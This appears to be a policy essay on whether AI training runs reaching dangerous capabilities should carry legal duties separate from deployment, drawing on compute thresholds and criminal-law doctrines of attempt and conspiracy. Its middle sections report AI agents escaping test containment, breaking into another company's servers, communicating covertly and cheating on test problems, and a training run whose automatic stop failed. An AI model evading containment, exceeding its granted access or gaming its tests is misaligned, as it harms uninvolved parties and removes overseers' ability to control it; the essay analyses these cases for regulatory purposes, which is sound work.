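# Should training an AI model to a dangerous capability be regulated separately from deploying it?

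## The stages of building an AI model, and where a legal duty can attach

An AI model is software that learns from data to do tasks such as writing text, answering scientific questions or producing computer code. Its developer trains it first and offers it to the public later, if at all. Training can give a model a dangerous capability, one that could materially contribute to mass harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. Laws on dangerous products mostly take effect when somebody sells or releases the product. With AI, a dangerous capability can therefore exist for a time while the law requires nothing of the people who hold it.

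Some industries already have duties that begin earlier. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that drug companies in the United States submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, and that nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. They argue that AI laws have inherited the assumptions of product markets, in which development ends before deployment starts, risk comes from outside users, and obligations begin when the product reaches the market. How well those assumptions fit AI depends on how developers build a model.

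### A model's life, in order

A developer first decides how large the model will be, what data it will learn from and how many chips will train it. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Staff then collect, clean and filter the data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge before training begins.

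Pretraining comes next. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For practical purposes, the resulting weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

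The developer then refines the result. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this later phase and from giving models more computation when they are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, so "training run" has to mean all the computation that sets the weights, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

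Developers alternate between this refinement and testing. In a capability test, the tester gives the model tasks that stand in for dangerous work, such as finding a flaw in real software and writing code to exploit it, and compares the score with a preset threshold. A high score is good evidence that the model has the capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester may have given the model the wrong tools or prompted it badly. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go undetected. Testing therefore may not give lawmakers a clear yes or no. In 2025, for example, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

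Once a model works, the developer's own staff are often the first to use it. This is internal use, which much of the literature calls "internal deployment". Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development by whether the system is already performing tasks and producing value inside the organisation. Employees may work with a "helpful-only" version, built to comply with any request, and may let it read private code or start new training runs.

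Deployment here means making the model available to people outside the developer. Usually they reach it through a website or a programming interface while the weights stay on computers the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Some developers instead release the weights for anyone to download. After that, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

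These stages do not always happen in order. A company may be selling one version of a model, using a newer one internally and training a third. Companies also often fine-tune a model again after release, so a single model can go through training, testing and use several times.

### Compute thresholds

Since nobody can measure a capability before it exists, lawmakers have looked for something they can measure. A compute threshold is a number of training operations, roughly single additions or multiplications, above which a rule applies. For the commonest type of language model, engineers allow about two operations per weight to process each piece of text and about four more to work out the correction, which gives a simple estimate:

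operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of pieces of text

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion pieces of text would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act but below the 10^26 threshold in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

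This calculation appeals to legislators because a developer can do it before training begins. But it measures the effort that goes into training, and newer training methods have weakened the connection between that effort and capability.

### Where a duty can begin

A legal duty needs an event to trigger it. The five obvious candidates differ in how much anyone knows about the model when they occur.

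| The duty begins | Event that starts it | What the developer knows by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | A plan to train above a set amount of compute | Size, data and planned computation |
| During training | The start of the run, or the crossing of a threshold | Test results from partly trained versions |
| On discovery | A test or incident that reveals a dangerous capability | That capability, as far as the test brought it out |
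| At internal use | Staff or internal systems start working with the model | Test results, then the model's behaviour at work |
| At deployment | Outsiders gain access for use | All of this, and soon what outsiders find |

Discovery has no fixed place in the sequence. It can happen halfway through a training run or a year after release.

The table has no row for acquisition, the point at which training has given the model the capability, because nobody can observe that point directly. A capability may build up gradually over many adjustments of the weights, and the developer learns of it only when somebody tests for it. If a statute imposed a duty from the moment of acquisition, the people bound by it would have no way of knowing that the duty had begun. A training trigger, a rule under which duties begin when a model is trained or its training starts, therefore has to depend on something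 observable, such as the start of the run, and apply to a class of runs in which acquisition is likely enough to matter.

A model can acquire a dangerous capability before its developer discovers it, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after further tests, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. Astra had acquired the capability earlier, but neither post gives the date, and perhaps nobody could.

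OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* already distinguishes these points. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold. Once the company discovers that a model has reached the higher "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

Acquisition also needs to be separated from internal use, since the common phrase "before deployment" covers both. A law that requires tests before deployment would allow a company to use a model internally for a year and test it the week before launch. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53), a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), so a model that never leaves the company never needs one. SB 53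 separately requires a published framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement applies to models that staff are using, but it does not obviously apply to a model that has finished training and is in storage, although its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

### What a deployment trigger leaves out

How much a deployment trigger misses depends on how the statute defines "deploy." The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines it narrowly, as making a frontier model available in interstate or foreign commerce to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access that the third party receives for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

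Suppose a company trains a model that can break into well-protected computer systems. It keeps the weights on its own servers, and two thousand employees work with the model every day. A contractor has access in order to help with the next round of training, and an outside laboratory has access in order to test it. Under the bill's definition the company has deployed nothing. If a spy then copies the weights, the company has still deployed nothing, because it did not make them available to anyone. A duty that began only at deployment would never begin. (The bill does not rest everything on this word: it also counts as a frontier developer a company that has merely started to train a large enough model.)

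*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. It found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. A court might accept the broader reading, but it would still cover only models in use, not those that are partly trained or stored. Some lawmakers may therefore want a legal duty triggered by training itself.

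### How much a duty can demand

Lawmakers can choose when a duty begins separately from how much it demands, so a duty that begins early can be much lighter than one that begins late.

The lightest duty is to notify an authority that a large training run is under way or that a test has revealed something dangerous. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in June 2026, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. Security and testing duties are stricter: the developer must guard the weights and run capability tests at set intervals, but may continue working. Under a permission rule, such as a licence, the developer must wait for approval from an authority, which may refuse. A prohibition forbids the run altogether.

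*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that disclosure is the most common type of intervention in American state law and among the least controversial ways to regulate developers. More preventive measures, such as licensing, require lawmakers to predict harms in advance and risk restricting conduct outside the rule's purpose. The risk grows as the duty applies earlier in development and becomes more burdensome. A mistaken ban can end a line of research, which is a much greater harm than the few hours of paperwork a mistaken duty to notify would create.

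The steps on this scale can overlap. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This requirement would be a duty of testing if the developer could judge its own documentation and proceed, but a permission rule if a public agency had to accept the documentation first.

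### Regulatory duties and crimes

Any of these duties also needs a consequence for breach, which can come from regulation or criminal law. A regulatory duty directs a business to do something, and the usual sanction is a fine or an order to comply. SB 53 belongs to this type. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, California's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1,000,000 if it fails to report a safety incident or to follow its own framework. A crime carries public condemnation and often the threat of prison. Curl and Rozenshtein also cite a 2026 Tennessee bill that would make it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support. The bill is not aimed at mass harm, but it would make the training itself a crime, even if the model were never released. The two categories overlap, since legislatures sometimes make the breach of a regulatory duty a crime, as with driving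 without a licence.

Most serious crimes have a conduct element, which is what the person must have done, and a mental element, which is what the person must have intended, known or risked. A diner who takes someone else's umbrella has met the conduct element of theft, but she isn't a thief if she thought the umbrella was hers. If training a model to a dangerous capability were a crime, the conduct would be fairly easy to describe. The mental element would be harder, because a developer may produce a dangerous capability without wanting or noticing it.

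Criminal law also contains inchoate offences, which are complete before the intended harm occurs. Someone who poisons a colleague's coffee is guilty of attempted murder even if the colleague never drinks it. Courts and legislatures have long argued about how early such liability may start, and whether buying the poison would be enough. They have to weigh the value of stepping in early against the danger of punishing people who would have done no harm. Regulating training involves much the same choice, so criminal law is a natural comparison even for duties that carry no criminal penalty.

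The question is whether the law should impose duties on a training run that gives a model a dangerous capability, or is likely to, and whether those duties should bind the developer even if it never uses the model internally or deploys it.

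## How a model can cause harm before it is released

Regulating a developer who never releases a model makes little sense unless the unreleased model can hurt people outside the company. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, argued that it can in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). According to METR, crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys work well because the main risk is to customers, who encounter the product only after the company sells it. A powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, even while the developer is only storing it or using it internally, so a test just before release comes too late to protect them. METR thinks such tests are probably still necessary, because they can prevent misuse by outsiders, but not sufficient.

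METR described three ways harm could occur: thieves could copy the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it. METR also mentioned in passing that developers could use their models to build the next ones faster, a possibility that has since become more pressing.

It matters to lawmakers whether the danger comes from having a model or from running it, because a developer who switches the model off ends only the danger of running it. The danger of having it lasts as long as the weights exist.

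### Theft of the weights

Someone can steal a model whenever the developer has its weights, even if they are in storage. METR therefore calls training much less reversible than use. Withdrawing a model from customers or staff ends the risks of their using it, but stopping a training run does not protect the weights it has already produced. The thief must run the model to do any damage, but can do so on other computers, without the developer's filters or monitoring.

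METR recommends that developers secure their weights before they build anything more powerful. It also concedes that keeping a model secret gives some protection, because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of. Requiring developers to announce dangerous capabilities publicly could therefore make theft more likely. Having them report confidentially to an authority would mostly avoid this problem.

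There is little public evidence on theft. A hacker broke into OpenAI in April 2023, but what the hacker obtained was minor compared with the unreleased models and internal systems that might have been within reach, according to a later account in The Blaze. OpenAI's executives did not tell the public or the FBI at the time. If a company can keep a break-in quiet, the lack of known thefts of leading models' weights is only weak evidence that none has happened.

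### Misuse by insiders

An employee could use an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, or a few executives could use one to gain power over others. This danger comes from running the model. (An employee who copies the weights and takes them elsewhere poses the danger of theft, already described.) Testing a model after staff have begun to use it is too late to prevent any earlier misuse, so METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum.

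METR gives no example of an insider doing this, and for now the argument rests on opportunity and motive. Restricting a model to a handful of people helps less than one might expect, because it reduces the number of colleagues who might notice abuse as well as the number of potential abusers.

### Models that act outside their limits

The evidence is much better for models that break out of the limits their developers set. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, without internet access.

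OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part and was also running with reduced safeguards.

The agents got past the controls and reached the internet on July 8. They were looking for answers to their test problems, and some inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of the production systems that run Hugging Face's service. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several groups of linked machines in less than 13 hours.

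According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company logged more than 17,000 events and found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets. It had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and call in outside investigators, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The intrusion harmed a company that had no part in the test, although the damage was far short of mass harm.

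Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems set off an investigation, and on July 20 the company connected that activity with the break-in. This was twelve days after the agents first reached the internet and nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

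OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw instances of unauthorized internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27 another alert led security staff to a test in which agents were probing the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI made repairs after an outage in early July and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents got out again a day later.

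All this harm came from running models, but it did not necessarily happen after training, because reinforcement learning also requires running the model. OpenAI traces the first unauthorised messages between agents to training runs in May. It also found that complex cheating and forbidden communication became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model both more likely to try similar methods in the July tests and more skilled at them.

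The design of the test contributed too. It had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way. The July incident complicates proposals to require early tests for dangerous capabilities, because it happened during such a test. A law requiring these tests would also have to require developers to contain them.

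The incident is also relevant to the risk of theft. After the break-in at Hugging Face, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and reached the credentials stored there. OpenAI does not report that they copied any weights, but it later moved the research model's weights into restricted storage. A determined intelligence service might well get further than these agents, which nobody had told to attack the company.

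### The pause in September

OpenAI tightened its controls, and ten weeks later another agent got online. On September 20, an agent in a training run was working on a search task with a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

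Sending questions to a chatbot does little harm in itself, but the episode undermined OpenAI's argument that the training was safe. That argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitoring worked, but the network restriction and the automatic stop failed.

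OpenAI abandoned that model's training. It also paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

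Such episodes may be fairly common. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn. That figure does not separate agents in training or testing from agents that customers were using, so it does not show how much of this activity happened before release. American lawmakers had already responded to the July break-in with a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system shut down.

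### Restrictions on Astra

Besides reacting to what its models did in the July and September incidents, OpenAI acted on what Astra might be able to do. In August, it gave two separate reasons for strengthening its safeguards throughout training: the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

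OpenAI also made its monitoring rules depend on capability. Under the new rules, software must read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of one version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is therefore not a clear example of a company withholding a model because it was too capable. The August restrictions are a closer example, although the July incident also prompted them.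 OpenAI took all of these measures voluntarily, and a competitor with the same test results might have carried on.

### Internal use that speeds up the next model

A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build a stronger one. Although this harms nobody directly, it could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare tests, security and laws. This risk arises only when the developer runs the model.

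The best estimate of the effect comes from an 11-week study that METR carried out at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between August and October 2026. METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, and staff surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

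At twice the pace, an improvement that once took a year takes six months. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, so the same improvement might take between about four and eleven months. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

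Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions.

The estimate supports concern about internal use in general more than about unreleased models. Anthropic's staff can also use the models that the company sells, and the figures do not show how much of the speed-up comes from the unreleased ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

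### Whether the evidence supports rules on acquisition

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no reason to regulate training a model to a dangerous capability. On this view, OpenAI's agents did harm because the company contained them badly and monitored them too little. The law should therefore require containment and monitoring and set conditions for internal use, but leave developers free to train what they like.

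OpenAI's own findings give considerable support to the view that better safeguards could have prevented most of the damage without limiting what the models could do. When its investigators reran the security test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made these findings after the incident, having improved its monitors with it in mind, and in September the activity was not stopped promptly despite a prompt alert.

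The sceptic is largely right about misuse by insiders and faster research. Both require someone to use the model, so rules on internal use could address them.

The sceptic is right that the law should respond to escapes by requiring containment rather than forbidding capabilities, but training has to trigger that duty. Agents broke their limits during training runs in May and again in September, and a rule that took effect only when staff began to work with a finished model would have missed both episodes. More capable models also need stricter containment. A weak model that reaches the internet can do little there, whereas the July agents found and used previously unknown security flaws.

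Theft is the hardest case for the sceptic, because a model can be stolen while nobody is using it, and rules on internal use would not protect it. The sceptic may fairly answer that guarding the weights is just another form of containment, but the guarding has to start by the time the weights are worth stealing. A model with a dangerous capability is worth stealing as soon as it acquires that capability, if not before. The argument for a duty that begins when a model acquires the capability therefore depends mainly on theft, for which there is much less public evidence than for escapes.

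## Preparation, attempt and conspiracy

Regulating acquisition because of the risk of theft means acting before anyone has been harmed, on the basis of what someone else might do later. Criminal courts regularly face both problems, mostly in robbery and murder cases, and they have several tests for how early the law may punish.

Two hypothetical cases help show what those tests would mean for AI. In the first, a man who wants to start an epidemic downloads a model with public weights and fine-tunes it at home to help him design a pathogen. In the second, a company trains a general model, partly for medical research. Its managers know that the model may gain the same skill and hope that it won't. When training ends, neither the man nor the company has used the model or shown it to anyone.

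### How close an attempt has to come

Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, which applies in England and Wales, a person commits an attempt by doing something "more than merely preparatory" to an offence, with intent to commit it. Parliament left the courts to decide where preparation ends. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law there, gave an easy example in a 2009 report. Someone who buys a knife, meaning to store it for some days and then kill with it, is not yet guilty of attempted murder.

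The difficult cases involve conduct just before the crime. In R v Geddes (1996), a trespasser was in a school lavatory with a large knife, rope and masking tape. Prosecutors argued that he was lying in wait to seize a boy, and a jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that he had only got ready and had not "actually tried" to commit the offence.

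The court in R v Campbell (1991) also treated the defendant's conduct as preparation for robbery, according to PastPaperHero, a revision guide for law students. Campbell was waiting outside a post office with a threatening note but had not gone in. *Criminal Law Directions* (Monaghan, 2022) describes two more cases. Gullefer jumped onto a greyhound track to disrupt a race and get his stake back, but this was still preparation because he had not yet asked for the money. In Tosti (1997), by contrast, men who had only examined the padlock on a barn door were guilty of attempted burglary.

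The men at the padlock had not obviously gone further than the man outside the post office. The Law Commission concluded that the Court of Appeal had been inconsistent, and it thought Geddes was wrongly decided. It pointed out that, on the reasoning in Geddes, a would-be strangler would not be guilty of attempted murder if a police officer grabbed his hands just before he attacked. Parliament eventually created a specific offence to cover facts like those in Geddes.

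American courts once drew the line in a similar place. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around the Bronx looking for an employee who was supposed to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. Police followed them and arrested them before they found him. The New York Court of Appeals had no doubt that Rizzo, one of the four, meant to commit robbery, but it held that an attempt requires "dangerous proximity to success", meaning that the crime would in all reasonable probability have happened without interference. The court reversed Rizzo's conviction because the men had not found the person they planned to rob.

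The judges began their opinion by praising the police for preventing a serious crime. They evidently saw no contradiction in this, since the state may have good reason to stop someone it has no right to punish for an attempt.

The Model Penal Code, a blueprint for American state law that a group of experts began drafting in the 1950s, moved the line between preparation and attempt to an earlier point. Under the text in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, a person is guilty once he takes a "substantial step" in a course of conduct that he plans to end in the crime, provided the step is "strongly corroborative" of his criminal purpose. This test depends on how much the person has already done, rather than on how much remains, as in Rizzo. The Code's list of possible substantial steps includes lying in wait and searching for the intended victim, so Geddes and Rizzo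 could both have lost under this rule. Connecticut has enacted almost the same wording, according to FindLaw.

The legal treatise section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* attributes the change to the view that someone who acts with a criminal purpose is dangerous enough to justify intervention, even if he is not yet close to completing the crime. Requiring corroboration reduces the risk that a jury will infer that purpose from innocent behaviour.

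If the man with the pathogen model intends murder, he still has to obtain a design, make the pathogen and release it. Under Geddes he has only equipped himself, and he is further from his victims than Rizzo was from the payroll. He might be guilty of attempt under the Model Penal Code, whose list also includes possessing materials specially designed for the crime. A jury could well decide that a model fine-tuned to design pathogens qualifies. The answer also depends on which crime he is attempting. Where a statute makes it an offence to produce the pathogen, he has fewer steps left than he would for murder, because he would commit that offence without releasing it.

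The case against the company fails at an earlier step, because the company does not intend the harm. Recklessness is enough for some offences, such as criminal damage. But the Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, explains that attempted criminal damage still requires intent to cause the damage. The Model Penal Code is slightly wider, because for crimes that involve causing a result it also covers someone who believes that his act will cause the result without his doing anything more. That rule might cover a company that was sure its model would lead to mass deaths, but it does not cover one that thinks such deaths possible and hopes to prevent them.

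A court can therefore acquit the company without asking how far its conduct had gone, even if the company trained a far more capable model than the man did, on thousands of times as many chips.

Intent can also help a court to interpret the conduct. A New Zealand court, quoted in an Oxford University Press (2018) update to a criminal law textbook, said that an act is easier to classify as preparation or attempt when it forms part of a known plan. It added that clear proof of intent cannot turn mere preparation into an attempt. If police found the man's written plan, they would understand why he had chosen his training data, whereas the company's documents would show only that it wanted a useful model.

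### Impossible crimes and changes of mind

A person can be guilty of attempting a crime that was impossible to commit. The 1981 Act provides for this expressly, and the House of Lords applied the rule in R v Shivpuri (1986) to a man who believed he was dealing in illegal drugs but had a harmless plant substance. Courts judge such a defendant on the facts as he believed them to be, but a mistaken belief that the law prohibits an act does not make that act a criminal attempt. For example, someone who imports snuff, wrongly believing that this is a crime, has not attempted an offence.

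This rule has an odd result when applied to AI. Once the man's conduct has gone far enough, it is no defence that his model is too weak to produce a working design. Yet the company has attempted nothing, even if its model can design a pathogen, because liability for attempt depends on what the trainer wants and believes. A legislature worried about what the model can do could not get a training trigger simply by extending the law of attempt.

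In England, someone who withdraws after passing the preparatory stage is still guilty of attempt. Many American jurisdictions allow a defence of renunciation, but only if the change of heart is complete and voluntary. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Voluntary Abandonment as a Defense to Attempt* (2015), the defence fails if the person stopped because detection had become more likely or the crime had become harder.

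The man might have this defence if he deleted his weights out of remorse, but not if he deleted them because he saw a police car outside. A regulator has less reason to care about motive. A company that deletes a dangerous model because an inspector is coming has still removed the danger, provided that no other copy exists.

### Crimes of preparation

Legislatures can criminalise conduct that comes before an attempt by creating an offence of preparation. Under section 5 of the United Kingdom's *Terrorism Act 2006*, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, commits an offence by engaging in "any conduct in preparation" for doing so. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

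According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, section 5 was meant to fill a gap left by the laws of attempt and conspiracy. Attempt did not cover merely preparatory acts, and conspiracy required an agreement. Both also required a specific offence, but someone might prepare for terrorism without having settled on a target. Section 5 applies whether or not the person has a particular act in mind.

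Almost any act could satisfy the conduct element of this offence, including renting a flat or buying a train ticket. Innocent people do both every day, so without proof of intention the offence would cover many ordinary activities. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore tells prosecutors that they must prove a specific intent to commit acts of terrorism. Where they can prove that intent, the offence covers everything from a minor role to the planning of multiple murders.

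Fine-tuning a model to design a pathogen would clearly count as conduct in preparation. Section 5 therefore applies while the person is still at his computer, as long as the epidemic he plans is terrorism. In British law this generally means that he wants to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. If he wants to kill for money, section 5 does not apply and prosecutors must rely on the law of attempt.

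The section does not apply to the company, because the company does not intend terrorism. Parliament could not solve this by deleting the words about intention, because a person can prepare only for something they have in mind. An offence that covered the company would need to describe the conduct much more exactly, for example as training above a compute threshold or continuing to train after a test has revealed a dangerous capability.

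Section 6 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* raises a similar difficulty. It punishes people for teaching terrorist skills only if they know that someone they are teaching intends to use those skills for terrorism. A company may well suspect that somebody will one day misuse its model, but it does not know this of any particular person, least of all before the model has any users.

The Law Commission opposed a general offence of preparing to commit any crime, even if prosecutors had to prove purpose. It accepted specific offences where a particular context requires them. Mass-casualty weapons are an obvious candidate, so the commission's caution does not count against a carefully defined offence aimed at people like the man.

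### Letting go of a risk

Some legal theorists think all these offences start too early. In *The Locus of Culpability*, a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012) hold that people become culpable only when they act in a way that "unleashes an unjustifiable risk of harm" and no longer have complete control over that risk. Whether the harm then happens makes no difference to their guilt. In a review of the book, Walen connects this view with the three theorists' concern for what people can control, which includes their choices but not the results once they have unleashed the risk.

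On this theory, someone who lights a long fuse and stands beside it is not culpable as long as he is certain he can still stamp it out, even if he intends to let it burn.

Alexander (2011), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, gives several reasons for not blaming people at the earlier stage. Someone who intends to commit a crime may change his mind. His intention is always conditional, since he would probably give up if the street were full of police. He also does not yet know the circumstances in which he would act, and these might make the act more or less blameworthy. If his resolve comes and goes, it is unclear how to count it. Alexander concludes that punishing inchoate crimes can only be preventive, because the offenders have not yet done anything to deserve punishment.

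Does training an AI model release a risk in this sense, or does only deployment? Publishing the weights is the clearest case of release because it can't be undone. A developer that offers the model through a website can still withdraw it, but not the answers people have already received. A model in storage is more like the fuse with someone standing beside it, since the developer can delete the weights at any time.

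But the developer's control may be less complete than it looks. Deleting the weights does not remove the risk once a thief has a copy. A developer can also lose some control during training. In September 2026, the automatic stop failed on an OpenAI training run, and OpenAI did not have complete control over the risk until staff ended the run by hand.

So training can release a risk before deployment. Whether it does depends more on how well the developer has secured the weights and contained the run than on what the model can do, although a more capable model makes any failure worse. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a company can point to its precautions and the benefits of its work.

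The theory reverses the usual treatment of the two trainers. The man has a finished model and a plan to commit murder, but he is not yet culpable, because he can still abandon both as long as he keeps the model to himself. The company might be culpable if it has started a run that it knows it cannot reliably stop. Many people will find it hard to accept that the man has done nothing wrong. Alexander and colleagues can reply that the police may still intervene to prevent the crime, as they did with Rizzo, but Alexander and colleagues cannot also claim that the man deserves punishment.

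Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, avoids this result by treating attacks and endangerments as different wrongs. An attack aims at harm, and Duff holds that this aim is part of what makes it wrong, even if the attack fails. Someone who has begun an attack is already doing wrong, though he could still stop. Endangerment means exposing others to a risk of harm without aiming to harm them. It is indirect if the harm would happen only if someone committed a further wrong.

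In Duff's terms, the man is preparing an attack, while the company is at most endangering people, and only indirectly where the danger comes from theft. This distinction suits the problem better than a single test of control because it lets the law condemn the man for his aim without attributing that aim to the company. It also implies that lawmakers worried about companies should create a duty or an offence based on risk rather than change the law of attempt.

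### Conspiracy

Conspiracy applies at an earlier stage than attempt. In England, two or more people are guilty as soon as they agree to commit a crime. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, they need not do anything to carry out the agreement, and repenting immediately afterwards may reduce a conspirator's sentence but does not undo the offence. The general federal statute in the United States also requires at least one conspirator to "do any act to effect the object of the conspiracy". This "overt act" can be innocent in itself, such as hiring a car. Rizzo and his companions had not come close enough to a robbery to be guilty of attempt, but they had agreed to commit one and had gone out to look for the victim.

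Suppose the man recruits a friend to collect training data, and they agree to release the pathogen when it is ready. In England both are guilty of conspiracy to murder before the fine-tuning begins. If the man works alone, he is not guilty of conspiracy at any stage.

The standard American argument for punishing an agreement to commit a crime separately from the crime itself comes from the US Supreme Court's *Callanan v. United States* (1961). Callanan had received consecutive twelve-year sentences, one of them suspended, for extortion and for conspiring to commit it. He argued that Congress had not meant to punish him twice. The court upheld the sentences five to four, reasoning that a group is more dangerous than an individual. Its members are more likely to succeed and less likely to back out, they can manage more complicated crimes, and they may go on to commit others they had not planned.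 The four dissenters read the statute differently but accepted that Congress could punish both crimes.

Katyal (2003), in *Conspiracy Theory*, looks for evidence behind these claims in economics and psychology. On the economic side, a bank robbery goes better if one person plans it, another keeps watch and several carry weapons. The psychological evidence concerns loyalty and conformity. In experiments by Solomon Asch, participants were asked which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave an obviously wrong answer, participants went along with it more than a third of the time, but they rarely did so if even one other person dissented. Katyal also cites interviews with thirty burglars, which found that burglars working in groups committed more burglaries and chose their targets more carefully.

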